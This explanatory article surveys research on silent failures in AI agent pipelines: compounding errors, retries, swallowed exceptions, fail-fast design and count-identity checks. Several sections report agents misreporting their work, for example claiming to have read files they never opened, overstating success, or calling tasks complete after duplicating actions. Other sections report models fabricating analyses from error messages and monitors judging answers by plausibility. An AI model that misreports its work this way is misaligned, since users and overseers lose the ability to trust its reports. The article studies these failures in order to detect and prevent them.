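In one condition, the agent started work on each bug with code where the project's developers had fixed the earlier bugs. In another, it started with code containing its own earlier fixes, good or bad, but in a fresh conversation. Averaged over models and set-ups, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in the first condition and 36.5% in the second. The difference appeared only after the first bug in a chain.

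| Model | Earlier bugs fixed by | First bug (%) | Second bug (%) | Third bug (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Developers | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | The agent | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Developers | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The agent | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |

Later bugs were no harder in themselves, since agents did better on them when the earlier fixes were sound.

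If GPT-5.5's results on the three bugs had been independent, it would have completed about 7% of chains on its own code (0.625 × 0.405 × 0.282), but it completed about 23%. Most of its successes on the third bug came in chains where it had also succeeded on the first two, and chains that started badly tended to stay bad. When errors cluster like this, multiplying average success rates underestimates how many runs are entirely clean and hides how concentrated the errors are in the other runs.

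Jin and colleagues then looked at 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from the developers' code. The researchers attribute these 318 failures to inherited state, but some may be due to chance, because a model can fix a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next.

When Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to a single shared file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one project, the developers' fix covered five files. The agent edited only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed because the supporting changes were missing. Whether the agent made an error is debatable, since those changes were not requested in the report. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could have inferred from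 the earlier reports.

When given its full conversation from the earlier bugs, the agent fixed 36.9% of bugs on average, almost the same as without it. GPT-5.5 gained a few points, but the other models did not. A record of how it made a change does not help an agent much if it has no reason to think the change was wrong.

### Why a checker may share the model's mistakes

The detection formula uses the same d for every step. A constant d is doubtful when a model checks its own work, because the errors it makes most often may be the ones it is least able to detect.

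Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found errors of this kind in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but in larger versions of the puzzle, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer did not help on those moves, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Voting reduces rare errors but reinforces common ones. If a model errs on a step 2% of the time, the majority of three independent attempts is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, but if it errs 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

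A few hard steps can also limit how much a checker helps. Suppose that in a run of 50 steps, one step has a 51% chance of error and each of the others has a 1% chance, so the average is still 2%. A checker that catches every error on the 49 easy steps but none on the hard one would look excellent on most of the pipeline, yet only 49% of runs would be correct.

The hard moves differed a lot between models, which suggests that a checker built on a different model might catch more errors. Pushkin and Abbé did not test this, and a puzzle with one correct next move is simpler than most pipeline work.

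Whether a model corrects a false claim also depends on where the claim appears to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues on identical false claims in mathematical and logical reasoning. Models explicitly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared in their own earlier reasoning. A separate reviewing call to the same model may therefore help, but it cannot supply missing information, such as the names of the clinic's other 70 patients.

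### Errors that do no harm

A single error does not always make a run fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp quote an earlier analysis of 150 traces (records of the steps in a run), which found that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs".

If a share h of the uncaught errors is harmless or gets corrected later, the chance of a correct result becomes (1 − e(1 − d)(1 − h))ⁿ. In the earlier example, h = 0.5 would raise it from 82% to about 90%. But correction has to come before any action the pipeline cannot undo. If the clinic's query had selected the wrong patients, a count made after the letters went out would have come too late.

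Correcting an error later also requires a step to have enough information to recognise it. Pushkin and Abbé describe a trade-off in giving the model only the current state of a puzzle. This protects it from the clutter and mistakes of earlier moves, and in their tests it generally worked better than solving the whole puzzle in one response, but it also leaves the model unable to detect that an earlier move was wrong.

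One remedy is to have the model plan eight moves ahead whenever several attempts at the next move disagree. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a reason to revise it. This way, o4-mini solved puzzles of up to 195 moves, whereas strict isolation failed beyond 143. Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves, but much of the gain came on hard moves, where errors had caused it to fail the puzzle.

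### Do agents have a half-life?

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing tasks because one agent may take ten steps to do the same task that takes another forty. The research organisation METR instead measures a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's original data from early 2025, this horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

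*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task fits those data roughly as well as METR's own curve. This model is the compounding formula in continuous form. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), so T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

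The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of the 59-minute 50% horizon. Ord thought this was close enough to the prediction, given the noise. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can mean failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

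Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate, concluding in 2026 that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). The hazard rate is the risk of failing at the next moment, given success so far. A declining rate would mean that an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second.

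Zhao argues that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose the risk is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of four hours. The agent then completes about 45% of one-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to that rate would predict 20% for two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 36%. The risk seems to fall only because the agent's successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easier group, with the four-hour half-life. Ord had noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

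Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the risk is constant within each task, the task length at which all four of four runs succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. In Zhao's model, this holds even if tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Zhao cites an analysis of two versions of METR's data in which the four-run horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. Within the model, this suggests that the risk rises during a task, whereas the simpler curve suggests that it falls.

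In another analysis that Zhao cites, repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, when about 60% would be expected if runs were independent. An agent seems to fail consistently on some tasks and succeed consistently on others, much as the models in the checkers puzzle failed consistently on certain moves.

Even this reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this assumption on two open reasoning models by doubling the number of steps and comparing accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version in all four experiments, and the longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. The error rate e can therefore depend on n, and a team that measures e on a short pilot and projects it to a longer pipeline may underestimate the longer pipeline's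 errors.

### Several agents and the figure of 17

Dividing work among agents changes how errors spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error planted in one agent's instructions. In a chain, the error advances one agent at a time. In a denser network, an agent may receive the same false claim from several neighbours, and each exposure makes it more likely to accept the claim. If each of three neighbours has an independent 30% chance of getting it to accept the claim, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

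Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared arrangements of agents in 260 configurations across six benchmarks, with equal computing budgets. Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrating agent assigned the work and checked the results. Decentralised agents debated one another, and the hybrid arrangement combined an orchestrator with some direct communication between agents.

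The result that attracts most attention is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent, because the single agent already failed 53.4% of the time, and doubling that rate would exceed 100%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives another limit. If n agents work on separate subtasks with independent errors, the whole system can fail at most n times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues' standard independent set-up used three agents, so under those conditions the limit would be three times.

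Kim and colleagues call the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 trace-level factors. They define these in words, as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents, estimated from the text in the traces. They put the task-level factor, which is the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, at about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing the average failure rates in their results gives similar values.

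| Arrangement | Average success (%) | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and the other arrangements failed at almost the same rate as a single agent. The trace-level factor is also hard to interpret as extra work, because independent agents needed only 58% more turns than one agent, the smallest increase of any team. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, the trace-level factor had no significant effect on performance by itself.

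Their counts of factual errors are more useful. Teams in which agents checked one another's work, or an orchestrator checked it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. But teams that made fewer factual errors did not always complete more tasks. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than one agent on financial analysis, which can be split into parallel parts, but 50.3% worse on a planning game where each move depends on the last. The clinic's pipeline is closer to the planning game, since no agent could usefully write letters before another had found the patients.

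### When nobody checks the whole

Dividing the work can also leave the final result unchecked, because each agent checks only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager split the job among eight coders. All agents in a team used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

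With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points with two less capable models.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the traces. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. The single agent's advantage over the team averaged 24 points across the models, but shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

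The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The model that labelled the traces knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its labels, though it had to support each one with a quotation. The task also forced a choice between safety and cost, so some of the gap may reflect different priorities rather than overlooked mistakes. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points. Differences in checking consistently explained part of the gap on that task for just one of the five models.

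Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were prompted to consider the safety of the whole system. The most dependable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and to make one coder responsible for the finished system, with permission to change any file in it.

If five agents each ran one step of the clinic's pipeline, none of them would compare the number of letters with the number of overdue patients unless someone assigned that task.

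## Retries, fallbacks and caught exceptions

No component in the clinic's pipeline detected that the list was short, but other silent failures begin with an error that a component does detect. Recovery code then retries the call, switches to a fallback or fills in an empty value, and the pipeline continues. This code often works as intended, but it can also remove the only sign that something went wrong.

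### What a retry can fix

If each try succeeds independently with probability q, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. When q is 50%, at least one of three tries succeeds 87.5% of the time, and at least one of five about 97%. The formula suits temporary faults that come with an error message, such as a timeout or a briefly locked database. It overestimates the chance of success when one cause blocks every try, for example when a service is down for an hour and the harness makes all its tries within ten seconds.

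Retries do not fix a persistent fault such as a missing permission. They also do not help with a wrong answer marked as a success, such as the well-formed but false sample count in Dip and colleagues' example, because no error triggers a retry. Even if the clinic's harness repeated its query, it would get the same 50 rows. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, truncated data likewise stayed truncated on every repeat.

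Suppose a pipeline meets 100 faults, of which 80 raise errors and 20 are silent. Of the 80, 60 are temporary and 20 are persistent. If each retry has a 50% chance of success, three retries clear about 52 of the temporary faults. The team sees its error count fall from 80 to about 28, but all 20 silent faults remain, and their share of the remaining faults rises from 20% to about 42%.

A successful retry may also leave no record. Client libraries often repeat a failed call before the model sees the error, so the model's context contains only the final success. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. A team that does not count retries cannot see that a service is getting worse until the retries run out.

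 A team that does not count retries cannot see that a service is getting worse until the retries run out.

### Actions that happen twice

Repeating a database query is usually harmless, but repeating an action may not be. When a refund request times out, the timeout doesn't show whether the request never reached the payment service or the confirmation never came back. If only the confirmation was lost, a retry issues a second refund.

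Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested four models in six simulated services, including billing, mail and software deployment, and used a hidden ledger to record every action that took effect. When something went wrong with a call, the models completed the task with each action done exactly once in 72% of runs. The figure fell to 50% when Li added a layer that retried failed calls up to three times without telling the model, as common client software does.

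Hidden retries would have looked better on ordinary measures. With them, agents still reached the required end result in practically every run, made fewer tool calls (6.6 on average, down from 8.7) and finished in less than half the simulated time. They were faster partly because they didn't see the timeout and so didn't stop to check.

When the stronger models did see the timeout, they usually checked whether the action had taken effect before repeating it. After a timeout, they duplicated only 0.5% of actions whose confirmation had been lost, but 56% of actions whose original request was still in transit. In the latter case, the check found nothing, so the agent repeated the action, and then the original request arrived too.

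Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Until a delayed request arrives, it looks like a lost one, so an agent that always resends lost requests will also resend some delayed ones. Agents that could not look up the result duplicated fewer actions (13%, against roughly 30% for agents that could) because they mostly asked a human operator.

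The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service carries out only one request with that label. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The key has to stay the same when the agent retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the action, its content and a time window. If code recomputed the key after the window had changed, the service would treat the retry as a new request.

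Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, so users had little chance of noticing. Li injected the faults, so these rates do not show how often duplicates occur in normal use. The agents also had instructions to perform every action exactly once. Removing that sentence raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% on faults that a look-up could resolve.

### Retrying until a check passes

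Many pipelines also retry when a check rejects a model's output. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and the check accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. On each try, the chance of a correct, accepted answer is a = τp, and the chance of any accepted answer is s = τp + f(1 − p). *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the chance of delivering a correct answer within N independent tries is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). More tries raise this chance toward a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, but never above it.

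For example, take a model that is right 20% of the time and a check that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. The pipeline delivers the first answer that passes.

| Maximum tries | Correct answer (%) | Wrong answer that passed (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 44.8 | 17.9 | 37.3 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 27.5 | 3.7 |

Ten tries more than triple both the number of correct answers and the number of silent failures. Almost all the visible failures disappear, and two in every seven delivered answers are wrong.

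The result is worse for a task the model cannot do at all. A wrong answer passes the check 10% of the time with one try, but 65% of the time with ten. Since real work mixes easy and hard tasks, an answer that passes on the tenth try is less trustworthy than one that passes on the first. A pipeline that discards its failed tries loses the record of how many tries an answer took.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in programming problems. They checked solutions with a benchmark's ordinary tests, then used a larger set of hidden tests to find out which were correct. Among solutions that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computing was free. The models are now old, but the ceiling on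 what retries can achieve applies to any model whose check sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Adding more checkers helps less if they make the same mistakes. In data Iyengar analysed, a third of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. Agents that write their own checks face a similar problem. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build software in stages, agents stopped when their own tests passed, although those tests poorly predicted whether the code would pass hidden tests.

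This could happen if the clinic added a check that rejects any list with a missing postal address. If the harness keeps prompting the model for a new list, one that leaves out the patients whose addresses are missing will pass.

### Fallbacks and swallowed exceptions

A fallback supplies a substitute, such as a weaker model or an older copy of the data, when the preferred source fails. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game that shows generic hints when its language model fails, and says that "the user may not even notice." That is reasonable in a game. But if the clinic's harness loaded last month's list when the database was down, some letters would go to patients who had since had their test, and newly overdue patients would get none. The staff could allow for this only if the list showed its date.

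An empty value substituted for a failed result can be even harder to notice. Programmers put code that might fail inside a try block, followed by instructions for handling any exception. Swallowing an exception means catching it and continuing without reporting it, for instance by returning an empty list. If the clinic's database rejected the login and the code returned an empty list, the model's output would be that no patients were overdue.

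Broad exception handling makes silent failures more likely because it catches errors the programmer did not anticipate. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system that lets programs call agents whose code can call further agents. A try block around the outermost call also catches unrelated compilation failures from the calls inside it. Wu describes an automated tool that added a faulty line to eight scripts. The line raised an exception in all eight, a guard caught it, and the scripts skipped their new validation step while every test passed.

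Some generated code reports success without doing the work. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) describes scripts that printed a success message and named an output file they had never written. The next component failed when it tried to open the file, so the error appeared one step after its source.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 human files of similar size in the same languages. An automated scanner flagged 263 cases of suppressed exceptions in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. It found almost no difference in fallbacks (33 against 35) or in ambiguous empty return values (30 against 32). The data give some support to the claim that coding agents suppress exceptions more often than people do, but none to the claim that they substitute default values more often.

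Even the first claim needs better evidence. Parris built the scanner, which flags suspicious patterns but cannot determine whether they are defects or who wrote them. The AI and human files also differ in purpose and source. In an earlier sample of 300 files from each group, AI and human Python files had almost equal rates of serious findings, but in the larger sample the AI files had more than twice the human rate. The result may depend heavily on which human files are used for comparison. Parris suggests that training rewards code that appears to run successfully, but has not tested this by comparing models before and after such training.

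Swallowed errors might survive testing because tests often miss error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents and found that error-handling code was the most consistently under-tested part. Tests missed as much as 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python. This does not show that the untested code was wrong.

### Warnings that disappear from reports

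A warning can also get lost when one step summarises another's output. Suppose the clinic's database tool had added a note that it was showing 50 of 120 rows. If the model still wrote "50 patients are overdue", the mail step would receive the number without the warning.

*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of omission by asking 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of runs, the agent did not open every file. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Runs with these misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file.

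Similar reports occur in ordinary software work. Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations in which an agent later admitted that its report was inaccurate. Overstated success was the most common problem, and users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out each case. The sample could not include cases that no one challenged. Another agent that resumes work from such a report may treat unfinished work as complete.

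Ordinary code can lose a warning in the same way. In one of Wu's cases, a daily digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The backup model provider had run out of free quota, and its response included that reason. Three layers of code each dropped part of the response, until only the general error remained.

### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

Wu's study examines these mechanisms in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its results to a user through messaging apps. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 checks on its configuration and behaviour. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator showed success, and sorted them by how the error escaped notice.

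| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour of the computer or operating system | 1 | An old command shell disabled a monitor's own alarm |
| Mistaken design assumption | 4 | A model left out one line, and every later field in a message moved up by one |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | An audit counted failed checks but ignored checks that had crashed |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into an industry analysis |
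| Missed operational step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | Nobody added a finished job to the schedule, so it never ran |

A false industry analysis began with one malformed character in text collected from the web. The character cut a request short, which triggered an error message. A logging function wrote that message to the channel that carried the job's data, and the system stored it as a research finding. A model asked to find themes in the stored material then wrote about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. The user received this analysis as a routine digest. The most important fix was a single instruction that sent log messages to a separate channel.

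Wu calls this behaviour fail-plausible, meaning that a system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. As in a gray failure, the monitor lacks evidence of a problem, but the user also receives apparent evidence that all is well. Wu considers this kind of failure specific to language model systems, but one of the four incidents weakens that claim because an ordinary script wrote the false output. After a model call failed, the script assembled leftover headings into a weekly review and recorded that the model had succeeded.

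Wu reports that the silences lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage during which three alarms failed. In the 60-day case, the operating system denied a backup job access to an external drive. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the investigation recorded as normal. Wu argues that the longest silences came from untested gaps between simple components, but 22 incidents is a small sample for establishing such a pattern.

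People discovered about 70% of the failures by looking at what the user saw, such as a digest that seemed shallow or failed to arrive. Automated tests discovered almost none, largely because a problem caught by a test never became a silent incident and so was not among the cases studied. Wu acknowledges that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

The same selection affects Wu's audit of the first 15 incidents. The existing checks would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. Incidents that the checks could stop would seldom have entered the sample, so a prevention rate near zero was almost guaranteed. Wu also judged that checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15 (87%), but this is a prediction about known problems, not a count of repeats blocked. Repairs could also cause new failures, as when a helper meant to add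 retries silently stopped twenty scripts partway through.

Wu designed and operated the system. Claude helped Wu build it, classify the incidents and draft the paper. No independent person checked the classification, although Wu has made all 22 incident reports public. The study gives detailed evidence of how silent failures can happen in a heavily tested system, but its percentages describe one assistant over eight weeks and exclude failures that nobody had noticed by the end.

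## Designs that stop and designs that carry on

When a component finds an error, a pipeline can either stop or recover and carry on. Engineers argued about this choice long before language models, and neither design is right for every system.

### The case for stopping

Shore (2004), in *Fail Fast*, recommends that a program fail "immediately and visibly" when something goes wrong. For example, a program might read its maximum number of connections from a configuration file. Programmers often have such a program assume a default, such as 10, if the setting is missing. If a developer then misspells the setting's name during an upgrade, the program seems to work, but customers later run into mysterious slowdowns whose cause can take days to find. If the program instead stops and names the missing setting, the developer loses about 30 seconds.

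The repair is quick because the program stops close to the fault. Shore therefore recommends assertions, particularly where components meet. An assertion tests a condition and raises an exception if it is false. The exception's message should give enough context for a repair. "Expected 120 rows, received 50" would help the clinic's staff more than "invalid list". Stopping early also keeps later steps from acting on the error, which matters more in a pipeline that sends letters than in one that only displays a number.

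Shore argues from experience and gives no measurements. The advice is also milder than its name suggests, since Shore thinks a program should never crash in front of customers. A program that processes a batch of transactions should have one general handler that abandons the failed transaction, pages an administrator and continues with the next. Unlike swallowing the exception, this alerts somebody to the failure. A later note, *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, adds that if users edit the configuration file, the program should still fail fast but report the problems in a friendlier way.

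### The case for carrying on

Stopping on an error makes a service unavailable to its users. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, took the opposite approach, carrying on, to an extreme. Their compiler made programs ignore any write outside the proper area of memory and supplied an invented value for any read outside it.

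One test of the new compiler used Mutt, a mail program that reserved too little memory when it converted certain folder names. Mutt crashed when built with an ordinary compiler. When built with a compiler that made programs stop on memory errors, it exited before its user interface appeared. With the new compiler, Mutt cut the folder name short, the mail server replied that no such folder existed, and the user could still read mail in other folders.

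Mutt recovered because a later step rejected the wrong name with an explicit error. The programs tested also handled each request separately, so an error in one had little effect on the next. Rinard and colleagues expected their method to work less well where a single error can spread through much of a computation, as it can in a pipeline. They also warned that developers who rely on it may take less care to remove errors.

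Stopping can do more damage than the original error. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes a rocket that broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. A routine for aligning the navigation unit before launch was still running, although it served no purpose after lift-off. It produced a number too large for its 16-bit format, which raised an exception. The specification required the unit to shut down after any exception. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The board concluded that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

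The rocket's main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and used it to steer. A component that signals its own failure protects a system only if the next component recognises the signal.

Checks also raise false alarms, and people learn to ignore them. Suppose a check examines 1,000 runs, of which 10 contain an error. If it catches eight of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs, staff receive about 58 alarms, 50 of them false. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts in hospitals can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones.

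*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at one Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts (92.2%) in 2020. But overriding an alert did not always mean ignoring it. The most common recorded reason, at 33%, was that the physician would monitor the patient as recommended.

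### What decides between them

The choice between stopping and carrying on depends first on whether anyone can undo the next action. A pipeline can safely go on to write a draft that a person will read, but it cannot recall a letter after posting it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they would do if wrong.

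Whether a pipeline should stop or carry on also depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −λ. Delivering an answer that is correct with probability p is worthwhile when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much. A partial answer can also be valuable, provided the user knows it is partial.

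Stopping is useful only if somebody can respond. A developer at a desk can fix a misspelled setting, but nobody could have restarted Ariane's navigation units in flight. A pipeline that stops on Friday night may do no work until Monday. That delay is acceptable for reminder letters but perhaps not for urgent test results.

A silent error makes p look higher than it is, so a designer needs some way to find evidence against a plausible result.

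### SilentGuard and the count identity

SilentGuard, a set of checks that Dip and colleagues built into a harness, gets this evidence by sending extra queries. The researchers saw the need for such checks when they surveyed 15 public research APIs and found silent faults in 11. They sent each API an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three queries with plausible but wrong filter names. They also tried a misspelled filter value and an oversized page request on 14 of the APIs.

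| Mistake in the request | APIs tested | APIs that failed silently | What those APIs returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter name | 15 | 10 | The unfiltered count |
| Misspelled filter value | 14 | 3 | The unfiltered count |
| Page larger than the limit | 14 | 6 | Fewer records than requested |

The largest error came from ChEMBL, a chemistry database, which returned a count of 2,921,148, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. At iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations, the count was less than twice the correct one and would have been much harder to notice. The researchers chose the wrong names themselves, so the survey shows how services handle such mistakes but not how often agents make them.

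SilentGuard's main check is whether the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not equals the total. In the clinic, 120 patients are overdue and 880 are not, which adds up to 1,000. If the database tool ignored the word "overdue", it would return 1,000 for both the "overdue" and "not overdue" queries, and the sum would be 2,000 instead of 1,000.

With several conditions, the harness tests each one while keeping the others fixed. Suppose the clinic wants overdue patients over 65, and 300 patients are over 65. If 45 of them are overdue, 255 must not be. In general, for a set of conditions F that includes C, the identity is

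N(F) + N(F with C negated) = N(F without C),

where N is the count that the API returns. Each condition needs two extra queries.

Dip and colleagues tested this on 36 counting tasks over a catalogue of 400 records. Agents built on seven open-weight models had to report how many records met two or three conditions. The service they queried returned only a number, so they could not inspect the records. In the faulted runs, the service had one of six silent faults, such as ignoring the last filter or combining conditions with "or" instead of "and". Repeating the query did not remove the fault.

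| Safeguard | Wrong (%) | Correct (%) | No count given (%) | Correct when there was no fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Second model reviews each call | 73.8 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 80.4 |
| Second model sees the check's results and advises | 71.2 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 86.5 |
| Warning from the check | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
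| Second model sees the check's results and can block | 6.1 | 3.5 | 90.4 | 81.7 |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

### Schema checks

A schema check is the cheapest of these devices. It sees only the form of a request or a result.

Rejecting invalid requests can still be very effective when the mistake is in the request. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a safeguard, 89.8% of answers were wrong and 3.5% were correct. When the harness rejected any parameter missing from the API's published list, 21.0% were wrong and 70.8% were correct. The harness returned an error with the permitted names, so the agent could correct its query. On these tasks, the full SilentGuard system did no better than this one check.

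The check does not work when the filter is part of a longer search string, because the parameter list does not describe the string's contents. It also misses invalid values for valid parameters. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, every answer was wrong despite the check.

### Warnings to the model

A warning can give the model any evidence that a check finds, but it doesn't prevent the model from reporting a wrong answer. In the counting tasks, a warning from the count check reduced wrong answers only from 74.0% to 70.1%. The models had not simply overlooked it. With an earlier version of the warning, their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 on runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

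Adding a short statement that the agent could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18.2%. This fits Sethi and colleagues' result from requiring a status line before each answer. But allowing the model to abstain had almost no effect when no check supplied evidence, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

The results of combining a warning with permission also varied widely by model, with wrong-answer rates from 0% to 59%. Newer models were not consistently better. Among three versions of GPT-5.6, the rate was 2.3% for Sol, 35.9% for Terra and 45.1% for Luna. These three models also answered fewer fault-free tasks correctly, 78.7% on average compared with 92.1% without a safeguard.

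### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model can detect a call to the wrong tool, an invented argument or an answer to a different question, but it can't detect when a record is missing from the response it reads.

Dip and colleagues tested the effects of the judge's evidence and its authority separately. A judge that could block results but did not see the extra queries left 70.8% of answers wrong. A judge that saw the queries but could only advise left 71.2% wrong, and agents reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. When the judge both saw the queries and could block results, 6.1% of answers were wrong. That judge still flagged 13.9% of fault-free runs as suspect, although the count identity always holds when a service applies its filters correctly.

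Kaynar and colleagues had a similar problem with the Monitor, a second model that supervised their agents during the run and reviewed the final answers. The first version judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The Monitor had no independent way to verify the answers, so it judged how plausible they looked.

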